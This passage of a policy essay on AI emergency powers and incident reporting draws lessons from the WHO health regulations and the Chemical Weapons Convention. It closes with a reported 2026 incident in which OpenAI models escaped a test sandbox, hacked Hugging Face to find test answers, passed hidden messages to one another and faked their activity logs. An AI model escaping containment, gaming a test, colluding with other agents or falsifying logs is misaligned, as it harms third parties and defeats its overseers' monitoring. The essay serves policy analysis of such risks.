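- how far the technique takes the user beyond tools that are already available
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
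- how easily someone could turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first measure. The scale could have given officials a reason to wait, although companies that profit from releasing models would have written the scale. It would also have been useless against a danger that didn't involve a jailbreak.

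A trigger based on severity requires some account of the threat, so it is hard to write one for unknown dangers. Procedural rules can be more general. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Congress could also make every restriction lapse after, say, 30 days unless officials show their evidence to a judge. Such a law would not specify when to impose a restriction, but it would limit the harm from a false alarm, so officials could justify acting on weaker evidence.

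Winter and Bullock accept that the executive would need to act very quickly if people lost control of a superintelligent system or a terrorist used AI to design a biological weapon. They still left wider emergency powers out of their proposal because a president could use them against domestic opponents. They point to the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials threatened the company with measures that could be valuable in a real emergency.

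That choice is defensible, but it may make the option hardest to exercise when the harm is greatest. An agency with excellent experts but no power to stop a model could only warn people. For very fast harms, securing model weights is probably the most useful item on the list, since it can prevent a theft without waiting for officials to recognise an emergency.

### Who controls the capacity

Critics also worry that regulators with new powers will imagine problems to use them on. Winter and Bullock reply that the measures mostly produce knowledge, and that Congress and the White House can supervise the agencies. The events of June partly support this reply, since the government needed no new powers. But White House supervision is no safeguard if the pressure to use the powers comes from the White House.

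By November the testing centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of Commerce. Legal protection for such bodies may be weakening too. A reader of Bullock's article pointed to *Trump v. Slaughter*, a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission.

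Winter and Bullock doubt that skill at testing models would add much to a government's power to oppress people. That seems right if the danger is mass surveillance or the use of force. But a politically loyal testing centre could pass a favoured company's model and find fault with a rival's, and if the tests were secret, outsiders would struggle to notice.

The administration has so far been secretive about its voluntary framework, which it finished in August but did not publish, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that open-source developers had largely missed out on a preview. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. In September the government reached an agreement with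 the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents. It then declined to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Secret criteria make the claim of negligible burdens harder to defend. A large developer that has read the framework can plan around a month of testing, while a newcomer has to guess at what it contains. An AEI article, written from a free-market position, warns that government vetting can become a barrier that protects established companies, and secrecy makes that more likely.

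Other critics want binding limits now. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that the June order created the right framework but failed to make it mandatory. Winter and Bullock argue that people who want strict rules should support capacity-building anyway, because it improves on the present situation and a ban on frontier development has no realistic chance of passing soon. This argument holds as long as legislators don't treat a new testing centre as a reason to put off everything else.

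Their own institute, LawAI, has since asked for firmer measures. After several failures to contain AI agents, it helped to organise a panel discussion and published a statement about the discussion from Mackenzie Arnold, who directs its US policy work. Arnold wrote that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". He called for mandatory incident reporting, the ability to investigate serious incidents, and well-defined government response capabilities before the next major incident.

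## Disease reporting after 2005: from a list of diseases to any event

Public health already has the kind of mandatory incident reporting that Arnold wants for AI. Under the International Health Regulations, 196 states must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about any event that may become an international emergency, even if its cause is unknown. Before 2005, they had to report only a few named diseases. Public health has therefore tried both threat-specific and general reporting duties, and several unexpected outbreaks have since tested the general one.

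### How SARS ended the old list

The Regulations of 1969 covered six diseases. Amendments in 1973 and 1981 cut the list to cholera, plague and yellow fever, partly because vaccination had wiped out smallpox. These rules did not require governments to report Ebola, which scientists identified in 1976, or AIDS, which doctors first described in 1981.

WHO's member states asked for a revision in 1995, but the work went slowly until severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in November 2002. The Chinese government did not report the outbreak to WHO until February 2003. The Regulations did not require an earlier report, because SARS was a new disease and so was not on the list. Travellers carried SARS to more than two dozen countries, and it killed 774 people. In May 2005 the member states adopted new Regulations, which took effect in June 2007.

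The old rules relied on governments to report their own outbreaks. Under the revised rules, WHO may also act on reports from other sources. It may ask the government concerned to verify them, and the government must give an initial reply within 24 hours.

### The decision procedure in Annex 2

Officials use Annex 2 of the Regulations to decide which events to report. WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* shows three routes by which an event can enter the procedure.

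| Route | What it covers | What the country must do |
|---|---|---|
| Always notified | Smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, SARS | Notify WHO of even a single case |
| Always assessed | Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and similar fevers, West Nile fever, some diseases of regional concern | Answer four questions |
| Any other event | Anything of potential international concern, including events with an unknown cause | Answer four questions |

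The questions are:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a substantial chance that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a substantial chance that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

If officials answer "yes" to any two questions, they must notify WHO. They have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and then 24 hours to send the notification, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*. If they answer "yes" to fewer than two, they must reassess the event when they learn more. If they know too little to answer the questions, they should still consult WHO under the Regulations.

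None of the questions requires a diagnosis. In the examples Annex 2 gives to guide the answers, cases among health workers suggest a serious impact, and an unknown cause makes an event unusual. WHO's *IHR Brief 2* explains that the duty covers events from "any origin or source", so it can apply to events other than infections, such as a chemical spill or contaminated food.

The general rule therefore still includes a short list of diseases that countries must always report. The list saves time when a single case is alarming enough that officials should report it without debate. Countries now assess cases of the three diseases on the old list before reporting them, presumably because many countries have routine cases of cholera that threaten nobody abroad. SARS was added to the short list only after it had caused an epidemic, which is typical of how such lists grow.

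### An unfamiliar illness at sea

On 2 May 2026 the United Kingdom notified WHO of a cluster of severe respiratory illness on a Dutch-flagged cruise ship in the Atlantic. Two people had died and a third was critically ill, according to EMPHNET's *Hantavirus cluster linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-country* (2026). A laboratory in South Africa identified a hantavirus in one patient the same day. It proved to be the Andes strain, a rare virus that can occasionally spread from person to person.

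The procedure works here without the laboratory result. Two deaths in a small group of passengers make the impact serious, and a cluster of severe illness with no known cause is unusual, so the event already has the two "yes" answers it needs. The answers to the other questions strengthen the case. WHO's *How a little-known virus on a cruise ship* (2026) reports that passengers from 23 countries were on board, which made international spread likely, and ports might well have turned the ship away.

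Hantavirus is on neither the old list nor the new ones. Under the rules of the 1980s, the UK would have had no duty to report it. But this was an easy test in some ways, because the ship had a known number of passengers and the countries involved had good laboratories.

### How officials answer the questions

Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, tested whether officials would reach the same decisions from the same facts. They wrote ten short descriptions of fictitious events, such as arsenic in drinking water and a pneumonia that had killed health workers, and invited the national offices responsible for contact with WHO to assess each one. Between November 2009 and January 2010, 142 of the 193 offices replied. Seven outside experts judged the same events, and the researchers treated an answer as correct if at least five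 experts gave it.

The experts considered five events notifiable and four not, and disagreed among themselves about an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. Typically, 82 percent of the national offices agreed with the experts on the notifiable events, but only about half did on the four others. The median office correctly identified four of the five notifiable events and two of the four that did not need reporting.

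Officials thus tended to report too much rather than too little, which is the safer mistake while reports are few. With more reports, the people receiving them could miss the real alarms among the false ones. Suppose officials assess 100 events, of which 10 need reporting, and make mistakes at the rates in the study. They would report 8 of those 10 and 45 of the other 90, so only 15 percent of their reports would be needed. An AI oversight office with a similarly broad rule would need enough staff to sort the reports it receives.

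Officials in 64 percent of the offices also used their own judgment and broke the two-"yes" rule at least once, usually by not reporting an event that met it. Following the rule strictly would have produced more false alarms without catching significantly more notifiable events. Agreement with the experts was slightly higher in offices that used Annex 2 more often and in those in richer countries, but these two factors together explained only 15 percent of the differences in scores.

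Some disagreements came from the definition. Officials could not agree whether bacteria resistant to all antibiotics were "unusual or unexpected", because doctors had been warning about growing resistance for years. Most officials considered the event serious, so their decision depended on whether it met this criterion. A rule based on surprise can miss a harm that develops slowly and is widely expected. Haustein and colleagues suggest adding more specific criteria for common events, although they praise the broad wording for making the Regulations "future-proof".

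The study measured what officials said they would do when given the facts, and the officials may have wanted to appear conscientious. WHO paid for the study and employed two of the researchers. The results also contrast with a WHO audit from the same period, which found that the national offices were "not yet a major source of early information". Since the officials could recognise a notifiable event on paper, Haustein and colleagues suspect that the problem was weak surveillance, poor information flow, or political and economic pressure within the countries.

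### When warnings arrive late

The delays in three major outbreaks help to locate the problem.

| Outbreak | First known or likely case | WHO's first report or alert | Emergency declared | Days from alert to declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola in West Africa | December 2013 | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Covid-19 | December 2019 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Ebola in Congo and Uganda | Probably February 2026 | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 |

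WHO declared an emergency faster in each successive outbreak. But in 2026 Ebola spread for about three months before it was detected, much as it had in 2014. Three outbreaks of different diseases cannot establish a trend, and a declaration does not stop a disease by itself. Still, these outbreaks suggest that a faster decision by WHO cannot make up for late detection.

The definition was not the main obstacle in any of the three. Ebola was on the list of diseases that must always be assessed before 2014, and most of the delay that year came after WHO knew about the outbreak. Covid-19 began as a pneumonia of unknown cause, which the general rule covered. WHO learned of it from a notice on a Wuhan health authority's website, asked China for verification on 1 January 2020 and got a reply on 3 January, later than the Regulations allow. On 22 and 23 January, WHO's expert committee split over whether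 to recommend declaring an emergency, and it agreed to do so only a week later.

The 2026 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows in more detail how detection can fail. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the Zaire type of Ebola. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) cites a Red Cross report that a series of deaths had frightened people in the Mongbwalu area since 30 March. Nobody can confirm that all these deaths were from Ebola. Genetic analysis later suggested that the outbreak had begun as early as February. Health workers had mistaken several early infections for more familiar diseases such as malaria.

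On 5 May WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu that had killed four health workers in four days. Those facts alone would have justified answering "yes" on both seriousness and unusualness. But the provincial laboratory tested 20 samples with the standard Ebola test, and all came back negative (WHO 2026). That test was designed for the Zaire type. Local authorities concluded from negative results that the illness was not Ebola, according to KAFE's *Congo reports sharp rise in Ebola cases*. Only laboratories in Kinshasa, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and in rebel-held Goma could test for the Bundibugyo type. The Kinshasa laboratory confirmed Bundibugyo about ten days after the alert.

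The failure resembles the one at MIT, where programmers trusted a network that checked for only one kind of error. Congo had a general duty to report, and this was its 17th Ebola outbreak. But in practice the answer depended on a test for the type of virus people expected. A negative result should have made the illness more alarming, because people were still dying from an unknown cause.

When WHO declared an emergency, it was still following up with Congo and Uganda about their official notifications. WHO (2026) noted three days later that its director-general had never before declared an emergency without convening the expert committee first. Evidently, the formal procedure was not the main reason WHO acted quickly. By 17 November there were 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Even with an earlier warning,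 the outbreak would have been hard to control because of fighting in the region and the lack of an approved vaccine or treatment.

### The capacity to notice

A duty to report achieves little in a country that cannot detect outbreaks, so the 2005 Regulations also required every state to develop certain core capacities. Local health services, for example, must be able to detect "disease or death above expected levels for the particular time and place". This test is general because it depends on excess deaths rather than on a named disease. But it works only if somebody counts deaths in normal times, so that officials know what level to expect.

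States had five years to build these capacities, until June 2012. They could get two more years by showing a need and presenting a plan, and up to another two in exceptional circumstances. By November 2014 only 64 states, about a third, had told WHO that they met the standard. Another 81 had asked for a second extension, and 48 had not told WHO what they intended to do. The states assessed themselves, so fewer than 64 may have met the standard.

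Countries can also detect a danger and still do little about it. Mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, had circulated in Central and West Africa for over 50 years before it spread worldwide in 2022 and WHO declared an emergency. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports on a review by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. Els Torreele, who wrote the review, said there were signs in 2023 that cases in Congo were increasing and a new variant had arisen, but "nobody was really listening until August 2024", when WHO declared a second emergency. Rich countries had received vaccines after the first declaration, but Congo had not.

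Torreele and Helen Clark, the panel's co-chair, argue that spending on local health care would prevent more emergencies than better alarms would. They are campaigning for that spending, but the mpox case supports their argument. Mpox was a known disease, the signals were visible and the rule covered them, so no change to the definition would have helped.

### The cost of speaking up

A country that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourism. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported Omicron, a new variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and many governments responded by banning flights from southern Africa. Under Annex 2, a risk of trade restrictions counts as a reason to notify WHO, so the events a government must report include those it has most reason to hide.

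The Regulations contain no fines for silence, but they do affect what a government gains by it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an announcement costs a country 100 units in lost trade. If the country stays silent and outsiders reveal the outbreak, it loses the same 100 units and another 20 through damage to its reputation. With a probability p of exposure, silence costs 120p on average. A government that cares only about these losses will report if

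120p > 100

so p has to exceed 5/6, or about 83 percent. If early international help would save the country 40 units, reporting costs only 60, and p has to exceed 1/2. If other countries also kept more of their trade open, so that the trade loss fell to 50, reporting would cost just 10. Silence would cost 70p, and a 1 in 7 chance of exposure would be enough.

The Regulations are meant to change all three quantities. WHO's right to use unofficial sources makes exposure more likely. If a government refuses WHO's offer to work together on a grave risk, WHO should share what it knows with other states. WHO must offer to help with the assessment, and it generally keeps a notification confidential until the event becomes an emergency or starts to spread abroad. It tries to reduce trade losses by advising other countries against restrictions. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo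 virus* (2026) told governments not to close their borders, because closures push people towards unmonitored crossings and hurt local economies. WHO's advice is not binding, however, as South Africa's case showed.

For AI developers, weak incentives to report would probably be a bigger problem than limited capacity to monitor. A large company can afford to monitor its models much better than a rural clinic can monitor its district. But it has commercial reasons to stay silent, and outsiders may not notice and report an event inside the company as frightened neighbours would report an outbreak, so an AI agency would depend more on employees and inspectors.

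### The amendments of 2024

After Covid-19, governments spent two years negotiating changes to the Regulations. They adopted the changes by consensus on 1 June 2024, and these took effect on 19 September 2025. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024) contains the text.

The change to the reporting rule is small. Annex 2 now specifically mentions clusters of severe acute respiratory disease "of unknown or novel cause" among the events that officials must assess. The general rule already covered such clusters, so the addition mainly makes them harder to overlook. The drafters described what an unfamiliar respiratory disease would look like before anyone had named it, rather than adding Covid-19 to the always-notified list. That description is more useful against the next new respiratory disease than listing Covid-19 would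 have been.

They also created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, an outbreak of a communicable disease must already be an international emergency and must meet four further conditions:

- it has spread widely in several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
- it exceeds, or is likely to exceed, what their health systems can handle
- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial social or economic disruption
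- it requires rapid and fair international action involving the whole of government and society.

This would not have helped in January 2020, when the committee was divided over whether to raise the existing alarm. A lower level of alarm, for worrying but still unclear events, might have been more useful.

Other changes, which deal with capacity and incentives, include a mechanism to coordinate funding, a committee of member states to support implementation, and a duty on WHO to help countries get vaccines, tests and medicines during an emergency. A government that expects vaccines in return for an early warning has more reason to give one. But governments have some reason to doubt that the vaccines will come, given Congo's experience with mpox, and the new text requires states to help one another only within their available resources.

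The amendments do not bind countries that reject them. New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025) reports that the United States formally rejected them on 18 July 2025.

The Bundibugyo outbreak probably began about five months after the amendments took effect. WHO decided in May that it was not a pandemic emergency. Five months was too short for new funding to put the right test in a provincial laboratory, so the outbreak is weak evidence about whether the promised help will work.

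## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a general ban with a specific inspection list

The revised disease rules combine a short list of always-notified diseases with a general duty to report. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, separates its general rule from its lists more sharply. It defines chemical weapons in general terms and uses three lists to determine most of what inspectors routinely check. In 2018 a nerve agent that met the definition but appeared on none of the lists killed a woman in England, and the treaty's members had to decide whether to change the lists.

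### What the treaty bans

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspection body, publishes the definition of a chemical weapon in Article II. A toxic chemical is any chemical, regardless of its origin or method of production, that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes. Under the general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

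The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A water company may keep tonnes of chlorine, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an army intends to gas people with it. The quantity condition helps when nobody can prove what the owner intends. A laboratory that tests protective suits needs only small samples of nerve agent, so a tonne would not fit that purpose.

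Because the definition names no chemicals, it covers those that nobody had invented when diplomats wrote it. It is less clear about exemptions. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), a report from that year's conference of member states, notes that the exemption for "law enforcement" is ambiguous because negotiators needed a compromise. More than twenty years later, members were still debating whether police could use airborne chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

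### What inspectors check

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention refers to the three lists of chemicals, called schedules, only as a means of applying verification measures. The schedules do not limit the ban. The Convention's *Annex on Chemicals* sets out what members should consider when they place a chemical on a schedule.

| List | Danger | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | A history as a chemical weapon, or a high risk of becoming one | Little or none |
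| Schedule 2 | A significant risk, as a weapon or as an ingredient of one | Some, but no large-scale commercial production |
| Schedule 3 | A history as a chemical weapon, or some other risk | Possibly large-scale commercial production |

Members declare their relevant sites, and inspectors visit to check the declarations. The rules are strictest for Schedule 1 chemicals. For example, a member may send them only to other members, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*.

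Some of the OPCW's work is not limited to listed chemicals. *Fundamental Provisions*, from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, notes that verification also extends to plants making certain unlisted organic chemicals. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes challenge inspections, which a member can request, and investigations of alleged use, neither of which requires a listed chemical.

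### The Novichok gap

Novichoks are nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed during the Cold War. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board discussed them in 2011, after a former Soviet scientist had described them in print. In *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology*, the board's chair, Mogl (2013), told members that it had "insufficient information" to comment on their existence or properties. The board made no specific recommendation to change the schedules and emphasised that the treaty's definition would cover any candidate weapon.

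The board was right about the law, but its answer left the agents outside routine monitoring. The criteria for Schedule 1 would have allowed members to list the agents before any attack, if they were toxic enough, had the other properties a weapon needs, and had little or no permitted use. But members first needed reliable information, and governments had fewer duties to supply it while the agents were unlisted.

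On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The British government blamed Russia, which denied involvement. In late June two residents of nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle. One of them, Dawn Sturgess, sprayed her wrists with its contents, which turned out to be the same poison, and died nine days later (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020, *Updating the CWC*).

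In *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, Kelle (2022), a senior policy officer at the OPCW at the time, describes the organization's response. At Britain's request, the OPCW collected its own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed which chemical the British had found. The members argued about who was responsible, but they did not have to argue about whether it was legal to poison people with an unlisted nerve agent, because the general definition already covered it.

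Listing Novichoks would have added routine oversight of permitted work, such as defence laboratories that make small amounts for testing. This was probably more important than the extra duties Masterson (2020) describes in *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds*, which are declaring and destroying the listed agents. That description seems too narrow, because members already had to declare and destroy any chemical weapons they owned. In March 2018, before Novichoks were listed, Britain accused Russia of failing to declare an old weapons programme.

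Some evidence suggests that this oversight had an effect. According to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, the 2024 edition of the OPCW's handbook covers 2,236 listed chemicals that members declared between 1997 and 2023, including 84 from the entries added after Salisbury. Members were apparently working with these chemicals, and the OPCW now had a regular way to learn about it.

An earlier listing would probably not have prevented the Salisbury attack. Routine inspections cover sites that governments have declared, and a government planning a secret assassination would not declare its laboratory. The amount needed to kill one person is also far too small for inspectors to notice missing from a country's chemical industry.

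### How the list changed

Amending the treaty itself is very hard. A majority of all members must vote in favour, none may vote against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* provides an easier procedure for the schedules. If the Executive Council, a smaller committee of members, recommends a change and nobody objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. One country can therefore delay a change to the schedules but cannot veto it.

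The United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed the main Novichok amendment. Kelle and Masterson give the dates:

| Step | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Three countries submit the proposal | None set | 16 October 2018 |
| The OPCW's director-general evaluates it | 60 days | 14 December 2018 |
| The Executive Council recommends it | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019 |
| Russia objects | 90 days | 9 April 2019 |
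| The conference adopts it | Next session | 27 November 2019 |
| The change takes effect | 180 days after notice | 7 June 2020 |

The first two time limits overlap, so an unopposed proposal can take effect in about 360 days (90 + 90 + 180). This one took 600 days, and Russia's objection accounts for most of the roughly eight-month difference.

More than seven months had passed between the Salisbury attack and the proposal. The scientific work took some of that time, but inexperience also contributed to the delay. Kelle recounts that Guatemala raised the idea of an amendment in April 2018 and that Russia soon asked the OPCW's staff to draft one. The countries calling for a change had not fully appreciated that only a member state can start the procedure. Nobody had changed the schedules since the treaty took effect in 1997, so diplomats had no practice. Internet engineers had a similar problem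 with extension mechanisms that nobody used.

Russia submitted its own package of five groups of chemicals. The Executive Council voted it down, largely because the OPCW's staff found that one group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Burundi objected to the rejection, so this package went to the conference too. Russia dropped the disputed group, and the conference adopted both proposals together within seconds.

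This was an achievement for governments that were accusing one another of breaking the treaty. The amendment also bound every member without ratification (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions*, 2019). The disease regulations, by contrast, let the United States reject their 2024 amendments.

The new list proved incomplete within eleven weeks. On 20 August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who survived. OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) concluded that the agent resembled some of the newly listed ones but was not on the list. The agent fell outside the families of chemicals in the joint proposal, even though those families had about 300 billion possible members by Kelle's partial count.

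Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, had identified a gap of this kind in an article published two months before the conference voted. He later said that the OPCW's findings pointed to an agent that fell within that gap. A faster procedure would not have closed the gap unless members had also acted on such warnings.

Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. In Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), five governments said that their laboratories had found a toxin from South American frogs in samples from Navalny, and that poisoning was highly likely to have killed him. Russia had attributed his death to natural causes. Mogl's 2013 remarks mention only two toxins on Schedule 1, and the frog toxin is not one of them. The five governments could still report a breach of the treaty to the OPCW, because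 the general definition covers poisons of any origin.

A clear breach does not guarantee a strong response. In October 2021, 45 countries formally asked Russia to explain the 2020 poisoning, and Russia sent a long collection of documents that did not address their questions. The number of countries asking rose to 55 the following month, but they did not request a challenge inspection at that stage. Kelle doubts that an inspection would have established who was responsible and thinks it would certainly have deepened the divisions among members.

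### Why keep a list at all

Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete but still considers the schedules useful. An inspector can compare the amount of a listed chemical in a storeroom with the amount its owner declared, but can't measure the owner's intentions that way. Kelle also notes that a chemist may find it straightforward to match a chemical to a broad family, while officials without that training may find it impractical. Software could help them, but governments would first have to agree on how to test and approve it.

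Companies can also see from the lists which products will lead to inspections. If inspectors could demand regular reports on anything toxic, almost every chemical manufacturer would face open-ended requests. The schedules reduce this problem by taking commercial use into account, though imperfectly. Mogl reported that some Schedule 1 agents occur as intermediates or impurities in ordinary manufacturing, where the science board saw no threat to the treaty's aims.

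Adding a chemical to a public list can be risky, because the description governments use to work out what to declare may also help a poisoner. According to Kelle, the example chemicals in the joint proposal had not previously appeared in open literature about Novichoks. Diplomats supporting the proposal indicated only that the Salisbury agent belonged to one of the families. The OPCW also kept the identifying details from Navalny's 2020 samples in a classified report. This risk is a reason to keep the public list fairly short and rely on the general ban to cover whatever members leave off it.

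### Looking beyond the list

Better laboratories could extend monitoring without imposing new duties on industry. OPCW inspectors identify samples by comparing them with a reference library. Mogl warned that inspectors might miss other poisons if the library included only listed chemicals. The Congolese laboratory that had only the standard Ebola test had the same problem in 2026. The science board recommended preparing for an attack that left clear evidence of poisoning but no trace of a listed chemical. The laboratories that examined the samples from Salisbury and, in 2020, from Navalny could evidently recognise unlisted agents.

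Inspectors can also check quantities without knowing the chemical in advance. The treaty's definition of a weapons production facility includes plants that make any chemical that could be used as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country concerned. Inspectors applying this rule could detect preparations for a war fought with an unfamiliar gas, but they would miss the small amount needed for an assassination.

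Neither approach has replaced the lists. The agenda for a science board meeting (OPCW, 2022) included one talk on "list-less challenges" and another on expanding the schedules.

### The hybrid applied to AI

An AI law could likewise combine a general duty with a specific monitoring list. It could require developers to report any event that caused or nearly caused serious harm, and separately list the capabilities they must test for and report on regularly. A developer that hid an unlisted kind of harm would still be breaking the law. The law should state, as Article II does, that the list exists only for monitoring. Otherwise a company could argue that the regulator had no authority over anything missing from it.

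The general purpose criterion would be harder to copy for AI. Nerve agents have almost no peaceful uses, so possession of a large stock is strong evidence of bad intent. A general-purpose AI model has many legitimate uses, and the person who intends harm is usually a user the developer has never met. A general duty to report harm is therefore easier to apply to AI than a general ban based on purpose.

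An AI regulator would also need a much faster way to change its list. Claude Fable 5 went from release to withdrawal and back in about three weeks in June 2026, while the Novichok amendment took 600 days. A national regulator could move faster because it does not need other governments to agree. It could let its own scientists propose additions, which would avoid a delay like the one before October 2018. It could also add an item provisionally, with immediate effect, and let the addition expire after six months unless officials justified it in public. This expiry rule would give companies some protection against careless additions. Reviewing the list every year, even when nothing alarming had happened, would give officials and companies practice with the procedure before an emergency.

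## The Hugging Face breach and the reporting laws of three US states

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". The laws define the term with a list of four categories and impose no general duty to report other events. Only California's law was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's computer systems. State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the breach.

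### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks and confined them to a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face.

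Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible.

OpenAI then gave limited access to outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigators reported in late August that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. They also reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

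### The four categories

According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the three states define a critical safety incident identically. The table summarises California's text, from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The definition applies only to frontier models, which the law identifies as those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

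| Category | What has to happen | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, alters them or copies them out, and this causes death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury | Control arguably lost, but no reported injury |
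| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, under further conditions | Disputed |

Three of the four categories apply only after someone has suffered harm. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it under the first category until somebody was hurt. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that studies threats to human survival, objected to this gap in San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*, saying that the theft of weights should be "a huge, huge red flag" in itself.

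The second category has limits besides the size of the harm. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

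The breach fits the second and third descriptions, so only its small scale kept it out of this category. The law also requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material". A disaster nobody could have foreseen would seem to fall outside the definition, however many people it killed. A court might read "foreseeable" generously, and evading a user's control could describe many strange events. Still, the word is awkward in a law meant to alert the state to new dangers.

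### Does the breach fit the fourth category?

The deception category doesn't require an injury, so the answer depends on it. It has four elements:

- the model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer"
- its purpose is "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer
- this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior"
- it happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

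When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions or had simply used every available means of solving the task. The August findings make deception much easier to establish. A false log entry also interferes with monitoring, so the breach probably meets the first two elements.

Sources disagree about the third. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that California's law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach arguably fell outside the exclusion.

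The statute supports Arnold and Llerena. It clearly does not exclude every evaluation, and it probably does not exclude OpenAI's test. The exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer to subvert the developer's controls, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment. The law also requires the state to ask, for every incident, whether it was associated with the internal use of a model, so the legislature evidently expected some reports about events inside companies. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test with the filters off invited the models to attack OpenAI's own controls, but it had set up those controls to keep the models contained.

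Arnold and Llerena consider the last element the hardest to meet. The breach injured nobody and caused limited financial loss. Better hacking skills may make a catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in AI, and the test would mean little if every improvement passed it. But the law's own list of catastrophic conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks and escaping the developer's control. A model that escapes and attacks an outside company can reasonably change people's estimate of the risk even if it does little damage. The law does not say how large an increase has to be or what to compare it with, so its text leaves open whether the breach meets this element.

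### Having to know the danger first

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The investigators published their findings about the faked logs later that month, so unless OpenAI had shared them privately, the state reached its conclusion without some of the best evidence on deception.

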